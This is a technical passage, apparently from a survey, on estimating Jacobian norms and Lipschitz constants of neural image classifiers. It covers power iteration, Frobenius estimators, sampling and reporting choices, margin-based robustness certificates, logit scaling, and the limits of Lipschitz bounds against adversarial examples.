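The run above started from a lucky direction. With a random start on the same matrix, the estimate has a 71 percent chance of being more than 10 percent too low after one product, 21 percent after two, 4 percent after three and 0.7 percent after four.

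Larger Jacobians can need more rounds. Naumov, Rakhuba and colleagues (2025), in *On Upper Bounds for the Matrix Spectral Norm*, bound the probability of a large error after two products in terms of the stable rank, $\rho = \|J\|_F^2 / \|J\|_2^2$. This number is 1 if a single singular value accounts for the whole matrix and $k$ if all $k$ are equal. For a random normal vector $Y$ and any $t$ between 0 and 1,

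$$P\left(\frac{\|J^\top J Y\|_2}{\|J Y\|_2} \le \sqrt{t}\,\|J\|_2\right) \le \chi_1^2\left(\frac{(\rho - 1)\,t}{1 - t}\right),$$

where $\chi_1^2(s)$ is the probability that the square of a standard normal number is at most $s$. The example matrix has $\rho = 1.03$. With $t = 0.81$, which corresponds to an estimate 10 percent too low, the bound is 28 percent, against the true 21 percent.

For classifiers with many classes, the bound is of no use after two products. In *Matrix-Free Two-to-Infinity and One-to-Two Norms Estimation*, Tsyganov, Frolov and colleagues (2025) measured an average stable rank of 32 for a WideResNet, a wide residual network, trained on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100. A matrix with one singular value of 1 and 99 of 0.56, for example, also has a stable rank of 32. Its spectral norm is 1, but a typical estimate is about 0.58 after two products and about 0.99 after eight.

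Johansson and colleagues report that one round was accurate enough for them, and that on a small convolutional network their method was about 100 times faster than computing the norm exactly. But all their networks had ten classes, so the stable rank could not exceed 10, and they used the estimate as a training penalty. *Model-Aware Regularization For Learning Approaches To Inverse Problems* compares three rounds of the matrix-free method with three rounds on the explicit Jacobian and finds almost identical results. This confirms that the matrix-free products are correct, but it does not measure the error from stopping after three rounds, because both computations stopped there.

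Ten rounds of power iteration on an ImageNet image take 20 products, while the exact method takes 1,000 backward passes. With ten classes, five rounds take as many products as the exact method, which has no truncation error, so power iteration is mainly useful for networks with many outputs.

A few products can also give an upper bound that holds with a chosen probability. For a random normal vector $X$, the probability that $\theta\|JX\|_2$ falls below the norm is at most $0.798/\theta$, so a 5 percent risk requires $\theta = 16$. Taking the largest of three such lengths reduces the factor to 2.17. For a matrix with many large singular values this is still far too high, because $\|JX\|_2$ is then close to the Frobenius norm, and at a stable rank of 32 the bound would be roughly twelve times the spectral norm. Naumov and colleagues combine one random length with a two-product power estimate:

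$$T = \theta\sqrt{\left(\frac{\|J^\top J X_1\|_2}{\|J X_1\|_2}\right)^2 + \|J X_2\|_2^2}.$$

The power estimate is good when the stable rank is low, and the random length is safely large when it is high, so one can set $\theta$ without knowing the singular values. In the reported tests, this estimator overshot less than the simpler ones at the same risk. The bound applies only to the Jacobian at one input and does not cover nearby inputs.

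### Estimating the Frobenius norm

The Frobenius norm needs no iteration. If $u$ is a random direction of length 1 among the $k$ logits, then

$$\|J\|_F^2 = k\,\mathbb{E}\,\|J^\top u\|_2^2,$$

so each backward pass with a random $u$ gives an unbiased estimate of the squared norm. Hoffman, Roberts and Yaida (2019), in *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization*, use this in place of the exact calculation, which takes one backward pass per class. The error falls with the square root of the number of random directions, and averaging over a batch of pictures reduces it further.

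For a single image, one random direction may not be enough. In the example, the true Frobenius norm is 3.464, but one direction can give anything from 0.83 to 4.83. Estimates vary less when many singular values contribute. If the random weights are normally distributed, the standard deviation of one estimate of the squared norm is at most a fraction $\sqrt{2/\rho}$ of the true value, where $\rho$ is the stable rank. For a stable rank of 32, this is 25 percent. However, a high stable rank slows the power iteration used to compute the spectral norm.

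Random vectors on the input side work too, since the squared Frobenius norm is also the average squared length of the Jacobian times a random input vector whose entries are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. *Jacobian Regularization Stabilizes Long-Term Integration of Neural Differential Equations* (2026) computes these products with forward-mode passes and recommends entries of +1 and −1, which give the estimate the smallest variance. In the example, (1, 1) gives 20 and (1, −1) gives 4, which average to the correct value of 12. *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data* (2026) describes both versions and a third that draws only vectors perpendicular to the input $x$, which leaves out the network's response to rescaling the whole picture.

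At a stable rank of 32, the Frobenius norm is 5.7 times as large as the spectral norm. If a penalty or a new architecture alters the stable rank, the two norms can change by different factors.

### How many samples

The maximum norm over a sample rises as the sample grows. Khromov and Singh measured this increase by computing a ResNet18's Jacobian norm at every image in the ImageNet training set and then drawing 1,000 random subsets of each size.

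| Pictures in the subset | Average maximum | Standard deviation | Below the full-set maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 220.50 | 23.72 | 20.9% |
| 100,000 | 234.95 | 23.49 | 15.7% |
| 200,000 | 249.28 | 21.24 | 10.5% |
| 300,000 | 257.02 | 18.85 | 7.8% |
| 400,000 | 262.15 | 16.86 | 5.9% |

These figures imply a full-set maximum of about 279. A sample of 400,000 pictures, a third of the data, contains the picture with the highest norm only about one time in three. Khromov and Singh chose 200,000 pictures for their ResNet50 as a compromise between the amount of computation and accuracy.

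In the table, the same network appears 19 percent more sensitive with 400,000 pictures than with 50,000. Two groups that each draw their own 50,000 pictures will typically get maxima that differ by tens of units, so a 10 percent difference between two networks could be due to the draw alone. Measuring both networks on the same pictures removes part of this noise.

On MNIST1D, the ratio of output change to input change between pairs of data points gave 8.84, while the largest Jacobian norm was 19.39. Khromov and Singh recorded both values at eight points during training, and the ratio was 26 to 55 percent lower each time. For the six CIFAR-10 networks that they attacked with PGD, they also computed the ratio between each picture and its attacked copy. The largest such ratio was 17 to 21 percent below the largest Jacobian norm at the original pictures.

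### Choices that change the reported number

**Mean, maximum or percentile.** Suppose 9,900 of 10,000 test pictures have a norm of 10 and the other 100 have a norm of 200. The median is then 10, the mean 11.9 and the maximum 200. The choice of statistic can also change how strongly the norm appears to depend on the architecture. Khromov and Singh fitted how the norm grows with depth beyond two hidden layers in fully connected networks trained on MNIST1D. In their fit, doubling the depth multiplied the maximum by about 4.1 and the mean by about 2.3.

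ImageNet's training set is about 25 times as large as its usual test set of 50,000 images, so the maximum norm over training images would tend to be higher even if the network behaved identically on both sets. Leaving out misclassified images affects the mean more than the maximum. In a ResNet20 trained on CIFAR-10, misclassified images had high norms more often than correctly classified ones, but the maximum was similar in both groups. The correlation between an image's loss and its norm was 0.03.

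The softmax has a Lipschitz constant of 1/2, so the norm for the probabilities is at most half the norm for the logits. It is usually much smaller, and in the small network at (1, 0.5) it is under a tenth of the logit norm. Khromov and Singh found a similar drop when they applied the softmax to a trained network. Their fully connected networks also apply a ReLU to the logits, which sets the Jacobian row of every negative logit to zero.

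Many image classifiers use batch normalisation, which rescales each internal feature by subtracting a mean and dividing by a standard deviation. In evaluation mode the layer uses stored averages for both, but in training mode it computes them from the current batch, so each image affects the outputs of the others. Johansson and colleagues therefore hold the mean and standard deviation fixed when they compute the norm.

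Batch normalisation can reduce the derivative to zero when a batch contains only two pictures. If their values for a feature are 3 and 1, the normalised values are 1 and −1. Raising the 3 to 3.2 changes the mean to 2.1 and the standard deviation to 1.1, so the normalised values do not change. With the standard deviation fixed at 1, the derivative would be 1. In general, for a picture with normalised value $z$ in a batch of $n$ pictures, the derivative of $z$ with respect to the picture's own feature value is $1 - (1 + z^2)/n$ times the derivative with the same mean and standard deviation held fixed. For 128 pictures and $z = 1$ the reduction is under 2 percent, but the stored averages can also differ from those of the batch.

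Most ImageNet classifiers receive pixel values that the user has scaled to lie between 0 and 1 and then normalised by subtracting a mean and dividing by a standard deviation of about 0.225. A change of 0.01 in a scaled pixel value therefore changes the network's input by about 0.044. By the chain rule, the Jacobian with respect to pixels is the Jacobian with respect to normalised inputs divided by 0.225, so a norm of 200 in normalised units is about 890 in pixel units.

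Hoffman and colleagues divide MNIST pixel values by 0.3081, which makes the norm about 3.2 times smaller. With pixels from 0 to 255, the norm would be 255 times smaller than with pixels from 0 to 1. Attack distances are usually in pixel units from 0 to 1, so multiplying one by a norm in normalised units understates the possible change in the ImageNet logits by a factor of about 4.4.

### Other ways to measure the changes

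Measuring the input or output change by something other than Euclidean length gives other norms of the Jacobian. The example matrix has the following norms.

| Input change | Output change | Norm of $J$ | How to find it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean length 1 | Euclidean length | 3.414 | Largest singular value |
| Euclidean length 1 | Largest change in one logit | 3.162 | Longest row |
| Absolute changes add up to 1 | Euclidean length | 3.162 | Longest column |
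| No input changes by more than 1 | Euclidean length | 4.472 | Reached at (1, 1) |
| No input changes by more than 1 | Largest change in one logit | 4 | Largest sum of absolute values in a row |

The differences can be much larger in high dimensions. For CIFAR-10, which has 3,072 input dimensions, the norm with a maximum-norm limit on the input and Euclidean output can be up to √3,072 ≈ 55 times the spectral norm.

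The row and column norms are easy to read from an explicit Jacobian but awkward to estimate from matrix-vector products alone. Researchers have adapted power iteration to estimate them, but Tsyganov and colleagues show that the adapted method can fail even on a diagonal matrix with entries 2 and 1, whose largest row length is 2. The method multiplies the matrix by a random vector and keeps only the row with the largest result. With a probability of about 0.295, it picks the second row, keeps that row at every later step, and returns 1. Ordinary power iteration on the same matrix converges to the correct value of 2 from almost every start.

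Their alternative, TwINEst, estimates all the lengths at once. The rows of their Jacobian are pixels, so their two-to-infinity norm is the length of the longest column in the layout used here. It is the greatest rate at which changing a single pixel value moves the logits. The squared column lengths are the diagonal entries of $J^\top J$, which the algorithm estimates in four steps.

1. Draw a vector $X$ with $d$ random entries of +1 and −1.
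2. Compute $J^\top(JX)$ with one forward-mode and one backward pass, and multiply each entry by the matching entry of $X$.
3. Average the results over $m$ such vectors and find the position $j$ of the largest entry.
4. Compute column $j$ exactly with one more forward-mode pass and return its length.

In the example, $J^\top J$ has the rows (10, 4) and (4, 2). The vector (1, 1) gives the estimates 14 and 6, and (1, −1) gives 6 and −2. Neither pair is close to the true values, 10 and 2, but the first column has the larger estimate in both, so the last step returns that column's exact length, 3.162. The algorithm can return the exact norm from noisy estimates as long as they identify the right column.

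The number of random vectors needed to guarantee the right answer grows as one over the square of the gap between the largest and second-largest squared lengths. On random 5,000 by 5,000 matrices with a gap of 0.1, the algorithm needed about 400 products to become consistently accurate. A second version, TwINEst++, uses a third of its products to find the directions that dominate the matrix and computes their contribution exactly. The number of random vectors it needs grows only as one over the gap.

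TwINEst++ converged much faster than the other methods on the Jacobian of a WideResNet with 3,072 inputs and 100 outputs, once it had used enough matrix-vector products to cover the rank of the matrix. But 100 backward passes, one per output, give the whole Jacobian and therefore every column length, so the exact method is better for a single measurement on such a network. The estimators are more useful when there are many outputs or when a rough value is enough, as in a training penalty.

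### What a report must state

Two reported norms are comparable if they use the same matrix, norm, input units and way of summarising the sample. A complete description might be "the maximum, over all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, of the spectral norm of the logit Jacobian, with batch normalisation in evaluation mode, pixels scaled from 0 to 1, and singular values computed from the full matrix". If the norms were computed by power iteration, the description should also give the number of iterations and, ideally, the error against the exact norm on a few images.

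Readers can correct for some differences between reported norms. Changing the pixel scale multiplies the norm by a known factor. If the three colour channels have slightly different standard deviations, as they do for ImageNet, that factor is uncertain by only about 2 percent. A Frobenius norm $F$ limits the spectral norm to between $F/\sqrt{k}$ and $F$, where $k$ is the number of classes. For ten classes, these bounds differ by a factor of about 3.2.

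Other differences require a new measurement, because one cannot compute the norm for the logits from the norm for the probabilities, or a maximum from a mean. To compare maxima from samples of different sizes, one needs the individual norms from the larger sample so that one can draw subsets of the smaller size.

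## The argument from a small norm to robustness

To conclude from a small Jacobian norm at a test point that the network is robust, one has to assume four things.

1. The network is close to linear near the input, so the Jacobian predicts how a perturbation changes the logits.
2. The norm at the input also holds in the rest of the ball of allowed perturbations.
3. The less the logits can change, the harder it is to change the predicted label.
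4. Euclidean length is the right measure for the perturbations that matter.

A ReLU network satisfies the first two assumptions exactly while the perturbed input stays inside one linear piece. For the network with three hidden units, at the input (1, 0.5), this holds up to a distance of 0.5, where the third unit switches on.

Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, used the linear approximation to construct adversarial examples. For a linear classifier, this method gives the smallest perturbation that changes the label. For a neural network, the perturbation may not change the label, so they repeated the calculation with different target values for the logit difference until it did. The first two assumptions fail much more severely in some networks (see the later discussion of gradient masking).

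### The margin certificate

With a valid Lipschitz constant, one can turn the third assumption into a theorem. Let $c$ be the predicted label and $j$ any other label. The difference $f_c - f_j$ is the dot product of the logits with a vector that has 1 in position $c$, −1 in position $j$ and 0 elsewhere. This vector has length $\sqrt{2}$. If a perturbation $\delta$ changes the logits by at most $L\|\delta\|_2$, it therefore changes the difference by at most $\sqrt{2}\,L\|\delta\|_2$. The label cannot change while this is less than the margin $M$, the gap between the largest logit and the next largest. The prediction is therefore safe within the radius

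$$r = \frac{M}{\sqrt{2}\,L}.$$

In *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018) prove this for a constant that holds everywhere. If $L$ holds only in a ball of radius $R$ around the input, the safe radius is the smaller of $R$ and $M/(\sqrt{2}L)$, because $L$ does not limit how fast the logits change outside the ball. A radius with such a proof is called a certificate. It guarantees that the predicted label stays the same within that radius, but not that the label is correct.

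Brau and colleagues compare two networks on the same CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary ResNet-56 had a margin of 10.2, which fell to zero within a distance of about 0.07. The other network was 1-Lipschitz (its global constant is at most 1) and had a certified radius of about 0.24, which by the formula requires a margin of only 0.34. The ResNet's margin fell by an average of about 146 per unit of distance, so its Jacobian norm must have exceeded 100 somewhere along the way.

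The factor is different for other norms. If we measure both input and output changes in the maximum norm, each logit can change by up to $L\epsilon$ and the difference of two logits by up to $2L\epsilon$, so the certificate is $M/(2L)$. *Sorting out Lipschitz function approximation* prints the condition for safety as $M > L\epsilon/2$, which allows a radius four times too large. A network with one input $x$ and logits $x$ and $-x$ is a counterexample. It has $L = 1$ and, at $x = 0.3$, a margin of 0.6. The printed condition would guarantee the label for changes up to 1.2, but a change of just over 0.3 reverses it.

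### With the pointwise norm, the radius is only an estimate

Treating a small Jacobian norm as evidence of robustness in effect replaces $L$ with $\|J(x)\|_2$. The result, $M/(\sqrt{2}\|J(x)\|_2)$, estimates the robust radius but does not guarantee it, because the norm may be larger elsewhere in the ball. Suppose we add 1 to the first logit of the small network. At (−1, −1) the margin is then 1 and the Jacobian is zero, so the estimated radius is infinite. But raising the second input by a little more than 2.5 changes the label.

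A constant that is slightly too small, such as one from a truncated power iteration, also invalidates a certificate. Brau and colleagues describe a formal check of the reference code for GloRo, a method for training certifiable networks. The check exposed flaws that let a network count as robust on 98.42 percent of MNIST test images at a distance of 1.58, although attacks found adversarial examples within that distance.

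### Gradients of logit differences

The factor $\sqrt{2}$ assumes the worst case, in which a perturbation raises one logit and lowers the other by the same amount. In the small network at (1, 0.5), the direction of greatest stretch raises both logits, by 3.154 and 1.307 per unit of length. Their difference changes by only 1.85, although the formula allows for 4.83.

Hein and Andriushchenko avoid this loss by bounding each difference $f_c - f_j$ directly. Its gradient is row $c$ of the Jacobian minus row $j$. Adding up the change along the straight line from $x$ to $x + \delta$ shows that the label cannot change within

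$$r = \max_{R>0}\,\min\left\{R,\ \min_{j\neq c}\frac{f_c(x)-f_j(x)}{\max_{\|y-x\|_2\le R}\|\nabla f_c(y)-\nabla f_j(y)\|_2}\right\}.$$

A larger $R$ can lower the fraction, because the ball may contain steeper places, but the guarantee cannot extend beyond the ball. For linear classifiers, the guaranteed radius is exactly the robust radius. The theorem assumes continuous derivatives, but for a ReLU network one can use the gradients of all the linear pieces that the ball touches.

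For the small network at (1, 0.5), where the margin is 2, the different bounds give these radii:

| Bound on sensitivity | Value | Radius |
|---|---|---|
| Layer product, times $\sqrt{2}$ | 6 | 0.333 |
| Global constant, times $\sqrt{2}$ | 5.657 | 0.354 |
| Constant of the first layer, times the length of the difference between the output weights of the two logits | 4.899 | 0.408 |
| Constant in the ball of radius 0.5, times $\sqrt{2}$ | 4.828 | 0.414 |
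| Largest gradient of the logit difference in the ball of radius 0.707 | 2.828 | 0.707 |

The nearest point where the two logits tie is (0, 0.5), at distance 1, so even the best certificate covers only 71 percent of the robust radius. The third row is a variant by Tsuzuku and colleagues that is easy to compute for deep networks.

The estimate can be too large if we use only the gradient at the input. At (1, 0.999) the margin is again 2 and the gradient of the logit difference is (2, 0), so the estimated radius is 1. But the third unit switches on just above this point, and the label changes at a distance of 0.708.

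Hein and Andriushchenko bounded the gradients in a ball for networks with a single hidden layer of 1,024 units and a smooth version of the ReLU. Within distance $R$ of the center, the input to a hidden unit can change by at most $R$ times the length of its weight vector, which limits the slope of that unit. Combining the worst cases for all pairs of units gives a bound on the gradient. On MNIST, the guarantee from a global bound on the logit difference was on average 21 to 69 percent as large as the guarantee from this local bound, depending on how they trained the network. On CIFAR-10, it was 13 to 24 percent as large.

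They explain that an ideal robust classifier is nearly flat over large regions and changes steeply between them, so the global Lipschitz constant describes only the steep parts. A theorem discussed under penalties and caps shows that a robust network can have a large global constant.

### Multiplying the logits by a constant

The third assumption can fail even when the first two hold. Suppose network A has a Jacobian norm of 10 throughout the ball and a margin of 8, while network B has a norm of 4 and a margin of 2. The certified radius is $8/(10\sqrt{2}) = 0.566$ for A and $2/(4\sqrt{2}) = 0.354$ for B, so A has the larger radius despite its larger norm.

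Multiplying all of A's logits by 0.1 reduces the norm from 10 to 1 and the margin from 8 to 0.8, so the radius is still 0.566. The largest logit at every input remains the largest, so every prediction and every adversarial example stays the same. Judged by the norm alone, though, A goes from 2.5 times as sensitive as B to a quarter as sensitive.

Galloway, Tanay and Taylor (2018), in *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay*, raise this objection to explaining robustness by the Lipschitz constant. They also show how the problem can arise in practice. In a ReLU network without biases, multiplying every weight by a positive number $\lambda$ multiplies the logits by $\lambda^l$, where $l$ is the number of layers. With ten layers and $\lambda = 0.9$, the logits and the Jacobian norm fall by 65 percent, but the predictions do not change.

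Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2021) point out in *Pay attention to your loss* that dividing the logits of any network by its Lipschitz constant produces a 1-Lipschitz network with the same accuracy and robustness. A Lipschitz constant of 1 therefore doesn't indicate robustness unless one also knows the margins.

Measurements on trained networks also show the problem. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Model Robustness via Fisher Information*, estimated the local Lipschitz constants of ResNet18 networks on three data sets and ran the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for a small perturbation that makes a wrong logit the largest.

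| Pictures | Estimated local constant | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Medical images | 0.57 | 37.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.29 | 62.1% |
| ImageNet | 0.17 | 95.2% |

Across data sets, the attack succeeded more often where the constant was smaller, but the data sets also differ in picture size and number of labels, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the norm. Comparing networks on the same data set is fairer. On CIFAR-10, a vision transformer had a smaller constant than a ResNet18 (0.25 versus 0.29), yet the Carlini–Wagner attack succeeded against it more often (39.4 percent versus 23.0 percent), and so did PGD (97.0 percent versus 89.2 percent).

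### Scale still matters during training

The usual reply is that training does not ignore the scale of the logits, because the loss depends on it. Galloway and colleagues work this out for a linear classifier with two labels, $y = 1$ and $y = -1$. Its output is $w^\top x + b = \|w\|_2\, d(x)$, where $d(x)$ is the distance from $x$ to the decision boundary, with a minus sign on one side. The loss for one picture is

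$$\log\left(1 + e^{-\|w\|_2\, y\, d(x)}\right).$$

Suppose one training point lies 0.1 inside the correct side of the boundary and another lies 0.1 inside the wrong side. If $\|w\|_2 = 1$, the derivative of the loss with respect to distance from the boundary is only 1.1 times as large for the misclassified point as for the correct one. If $\|w\|_2 = 50$, it is 148 times as large, so training does little to move the boundary further from points that are already correct. Keeping $\|w\|_2$ small during training therefore encourages larger distances from the boundary, on which robustness depends.

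Béthune and colleagues show that a cap on the Lipschitz constant works in the same way. Limiting a network's constant to $L$ is equivalent to training a 1-Lipschitz network and multiplying its logits by $L$, which they call the temperature, before computing the loss. A high temperature favours accuracy on the training set. With a suitable temperature, a small 1-Lipschitz convolutional network reached 88.2 percent validation accuracy on CIFAR-10. A very low temperature favours large average certificates over accuracy. In the extreme case, the network with the largest average certificate can misclassify almost half of the inputs, even if the two classes do not overlap.

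This reply is a good reason to limit the norm during training, but it doesn't make the norm a fair way to compare trained networks. Their margins can differ, and anyone can multiply a network's logits by a constant after training.

### Lipschitz-margin training

Tsuzuku and colleagues train directly for a certified radius $c$, which the user chooses. At each training step, the method computes an upper bound $L$ on the network's Lipschitz constant, adds $\sqrt{2}\,cL$ to every logit except that of the correct label, and computes the ordinary loss from the altered logits. The altered logits give the correct label for a picture only if the original margin is large enough to certify the radius $c$.

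At (1, 0.5) the small network's logits are 3.5 and 1.5, and its global constant is 4. For $c = 0.3$, the method adds 1.70 to the second logit, which becomes 3.20, so the first is still larger. For $c = 0.4$, it adds 2.26, and the second logit becomes 3.76, which is larger than the first. The loss then pushes the network to increase the margin or reduce the constant. Shrinking all the logits does not help, because the added amount shrinks in the same proportion.

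Computing the bound takes about as much work as adding one picture to the batch. Later methods use the same idea in other forms. GloRo treats certification as classification with an extra output label, "not certified". *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization* (2023) uses a separate Lipschitz bound for each pair of labels. This takes a lot of computation when there are many labels, since 1,000 labels form 499,500 pairs. The bounds are also still global, so they can be far too high near a particular picture.

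### Measures that allow for the margin

For a trained network, the simplest remedy is to divide the norm by the margin. The ratio $\sqrt{2}\|J(x)\|_2/M$ does not change when the logits are multiplied by a constant, and its reciprocal is the estimated radius. It has to be computed separately for each image, because averages can hide a vulnerable one. Suppose one image has a margin of 8 and a norm of 2, and another has a margin of 1 and a norm of 8. Their estimated radii are 2.83 and 0.088, but the average margin and average norm would give a radius of 0.64.

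The Jacobian norm also depends on terms that are added equally to every logit, and dividing by the margin doesn't correct for this. If we add $100x_1$ to both logits of the small network, the difference between them stays the same, so no prediction changes. But the rows of the Jacobian at (1, 0.5) become (103, 1) and (101, 1), which raises its norm from 3.414 to 144. The gradient of the logit difference is still (2, 0).

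Hein and Andriushchenko chose their training penalty for this reason. It is the squared length of the gradient difference between two labels, averaged over all pairs of labels and all training images, and it doesn't change when the same function of the input is added to every logit. It still depends on the scale of the logits, so comparing finished networks also requires dividing each gradient difference by the corresponding logit difference.

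Zhang and colleagues weight the Jacobian by the predicted probabilities. Their measure uses the Fisher information matrix with respect to the input,

$$F(x) = \sum_k p_k\, \nabla \log p_k\, (\nabla \log p_k)^\top = J^\top\left(\mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^\top\right)J,$$

where $p$ is the list of probabilities after the softmax. For a small perturbation, $\tfrac{1}{2}\delta^\top F\delta$ approximates the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much the probabilities change. The largest eigenvalue of $F$ therefore describes the most damaging direction. One can also think of $F$ as the variance of the Jacobian's rows if one picks each row with its predicted probability. It is close to zero if the network is almost certain of one label, and it ignores anything added equally to all logits.

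They bound the spectral norm of $F$ by $\max_k p_k(1-p_k)\,\|J\|_2^2$, which is too small by a factor of 2. For example, with two equally likely labels and the identity matrix as Jacobian, the norm of $F$ is 1/2 but the bound is 1/4.

If one wrong label is much more likely than the other wrong labels, $\|F(x)\|_2$ is approximately $e^{-M}$ times the squared length of the gradient of the logit difference. The norm therefore depends on the margin, but it still depends on the scale of the logits too. In the comparison below, A and B each have two logits that move in opposite directions.

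| Network | Jacobian norm | Margin | Radius | Fisher norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 8 | 0.566 | 0.067 |
| A, logits × 0.1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.566 | 0.43 |
| A, logits × 10 | 100 | 80 | 0.566 | about $10^{-31}$ |
| B | 4 | 2 | 0.354 | 3.4 |

The Fisher norm ranks A and B correctly here, but a network can lower it by becoming more confident without becoming more robust.

The method of averaging over pictures also matters. Zhang and colleagues report both the mean Fisher norm and the mean of its reciprocal. Only the mean reciprocal ranked the networks in the same order as the Carlini–Wagner attack, both for the three data sets in the table above and for four CIFAR-10 architectures. For one of these architectures, VGG16, the mean Fisher norm was 0.09 and the mean reciprocal was 97,686. If all pictures had the same Fisher norm, the mean reciprocal would be about 11, so pictures with extremely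 confident predictions must dominate the average.

### When Euclidean length is the wrong measure

Dirksen and colleagues note that for images, the constant of interest is typically the one for the maximum norm. With this norm, the largest change in a logit difference is the attack distance times the sum of the absolute values of the entries of its gradient.

Suppose two CIFAR-10 classifiers each have a logit difference whose gradient has Euclidean length 1. The first classifier's gradient is zero except at one pixel value, and the second's is spread evenly over all 3,072. An attack that can change every value by up to 8/255 changes the logit difference by at most 0.031 in the first and 1.74 in the second. The second network is therefore 55 times as sensitive to this attack, although the two gradients have the same spectral norm.

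A Euclidean certificate also covers maximum-norm perturbations, but only small ones. On CIFAR-10, a radius of 0.5 guarantees that the prediction won't change if each value changes by at most 2.3/255.

Some changes to an image are large in all of these norms but leave its content the same. Galloway and colleagues list results against an MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues had trained to resist attacks with a limited maximum norm. Adding the same constant to all pixels, rotating the images by 20 degrees before the attack, or flipping five pixels made the network perform worse than an undefended one. For text, a small Euclidean change to the input doesn't correspond to any edit that a person could make. Brau and colleagues describe a certificate that instead measures the change by the number of insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into another.

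### A constant classifier has a norm of zero

A network that returns the same logits for every input has a Jacobian norm of zero everywhere, and no perturbation can change its prediction, but it classifies only 10% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. The norm therefore has to be reported with the accuracy. Training only to reduce the norm moves a network towards this useless constant one. In Lipschitz-margin training, a constant classifier becomes the best solution when the chosen radius is extremely large.

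*The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data* excludes this case by limiting how much of the margin can come from constants. On one linear piece, the network is $f(z) = Jz + b$. If we extend this piece to the whole input space, the distance from $x$ to the boundary with label $j$ is

$$\frac{(J_c - J_j)\cdot x}{\|J_c - J_j\|_2} + \frac{b_c - b_j}{\|J_c - J_j\|_2},$$

where $J_c$ and $J_j$ are rows of the Jacobian. If the second term can be at most $\lambda$, the largest possible distance is $\|x\|_2 + \lambda$, and the network reaches it when $J_c - J_j$ points in the direction of $x$. The formula depends on the direction of the gradient difference, while its size cancels out if the constants scale with it. Driving the Jacobian to zero under weight decay, which also limits the constants, leaves the network unable to separate the classes.

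### Limits of Lipschitz bounds as a defence

Huster, Chiang and Chadha (2018), in *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples*, first show that a Lipschitz constant can in principle give strong robustness certificates. If any two training points with different labels are more than $c$ apart, there is a function with Lipschitz constant $2/c$ that classifies every training point correctly under all perturbations smaller than $c/2$. This function has a cone on each training point, of height 1 or −1 depending on the label, and is zero elsewhere.

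On CIFAR-10, 95 percent of images are at least 4.58 in Euclidean distance, or 0.392 in the maximum norm, from any image with a different label. Certificates of half these distances, 2.29 or 50/255, are therefore possible for these images. Huster and colleagues add that the cone function would probably perform poorly on new images.

The limit they found concerns the layer-product bound. The function $|x| = \max(0,x) + \max(0,-x)$ never has a slope steeper than 1. A ReLU network can compute it with two hidden units, but the layer product in the maximum norm is 2. They prove that no ReLU network can compute $|x|$ with a smaller layer product in that norm.

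The proof adds up the absolute changes in a function's slope along a line and the absolute slopes at both ends. For a network with layer product $k$, this total is at most $2k$. For $|x|$, the slope changes by 2 and the end slopes contribute 1 each, so the total is 4 and $k$ must be at least 2. A zigzag with $n$ bends and slopes of 1 and −1 needs a layer product of at least $n + 1$, although its Lipschitz constant is 1. A network trained to keep the product small therefore cannot learn functions that bend often, even if they are not steep.

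In experiments on MNIST, penalising the layer product increased the certified radii at first, but stronger penalties reduced accuracy and eventually stopped improving the certificates. Adding more layers helped only a little.

Huster and colleagues extend their theorem to the Euclidean norm with an inequality between matrix norms that does not hold in general. *Sorting out Lipschitz function approximation* proves a Euclidean version differently. If every weight matrix has a spectral norm of at most 1 and the network's gradient has length 1 almost everywhere, no layer can lengthen the gradient during the backward pass, so no layer can shorten it either. A ReLU would shorten it by switching off a unit that influences the output. Every unit that influences the output must therefore always be on, which makes the network linear.

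The same paper replaces the ReLU with GroupSort, which sorts the numbers in each small group. Sorting only changes their order, so it preserves the length of the gradient. To compute $|x|$, the first layer turns $x$ into the pair $(x/\sqrt{2},\, -x/\sqrt{2})$. GroupSort puts the larger number first, which gives $(|x|/\sqrt{2},\, -|x|/\sqrt{2})$, and the second layer subtracts the second number from the first and divides by $\sqrt{2}$. Both weight matrices have a spectral norm of 1, so the layer product is 1. Networks with such layers can approximate every 1-Lipschitz function that has one output. *Universal Lipschitz Approximation in Bounded Depth Neural Networks* (2019) formally defines this property.

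ReLU networks can also avoid the limit if they have residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output. The layer $x - 2\max(0,x)$ equals $-|x|$ and is 1-Lipschitz as a whole. *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets* (2025) proves that networks built from such layers can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function with a single output.

*Lipschitz neural networks are dense in the set of all Lipschitz functions* (Eckstein, 2020) shows that even networks with one hidden layer can do this if the limit applies to the true Lipschitz constant instead of the layer product. That result is harder to use because the true constant is hard to compute.

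For classification, Béthune and colleagues show that the constraint does not limit the decision boundary. They trained a 1-Lipschitz network to 99.96 percent accuracy on CIFAR-100 images with random labels. Huster's objection therefore no longer applies to the best current designs. However, these results show only that suitable networks exist, and training may not find one that is both accurate and robust on new images. Brau and colleagues point out that the approximation theorems cover functions with one output, and the corresponding question for several outputs is still open.

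## Training length, network width and optimiser

A network's Jacobian norm can change by a large factor with training length, network width and the optimiser (the rule for updating the weights), even if nobody tries to control it. A comparison of weight decay with another method is therefore informative only if both use the same training length, width and optimiser.

### Growth during training

Khromov and Singh trained a network with one hidden layer of 256 units on the 4,000 training examples of MNIST1D. They used stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the gradient of the loss on a small batch of examples and moves the weights a small step against it. The largest Jacobian norm at the training points grew 63-fold over 83,000 epochs, or passes through the training data. In a network with 65,536 hidden units it grew 40-fold. Both figures are averages over four runs.

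In one run at width 256, the norm rose from 0.37 to 7.97 in the first 5,000 epochs and reached 19.39 at epoch 50,000. After the early phase, it grew by about 38 percent with each doubling of training time. The fitted trend implies a rise of about 22 percent between epochs 60 and 90 for a ResNet50 on ImageNet, although that network was trained with a small weight decay.

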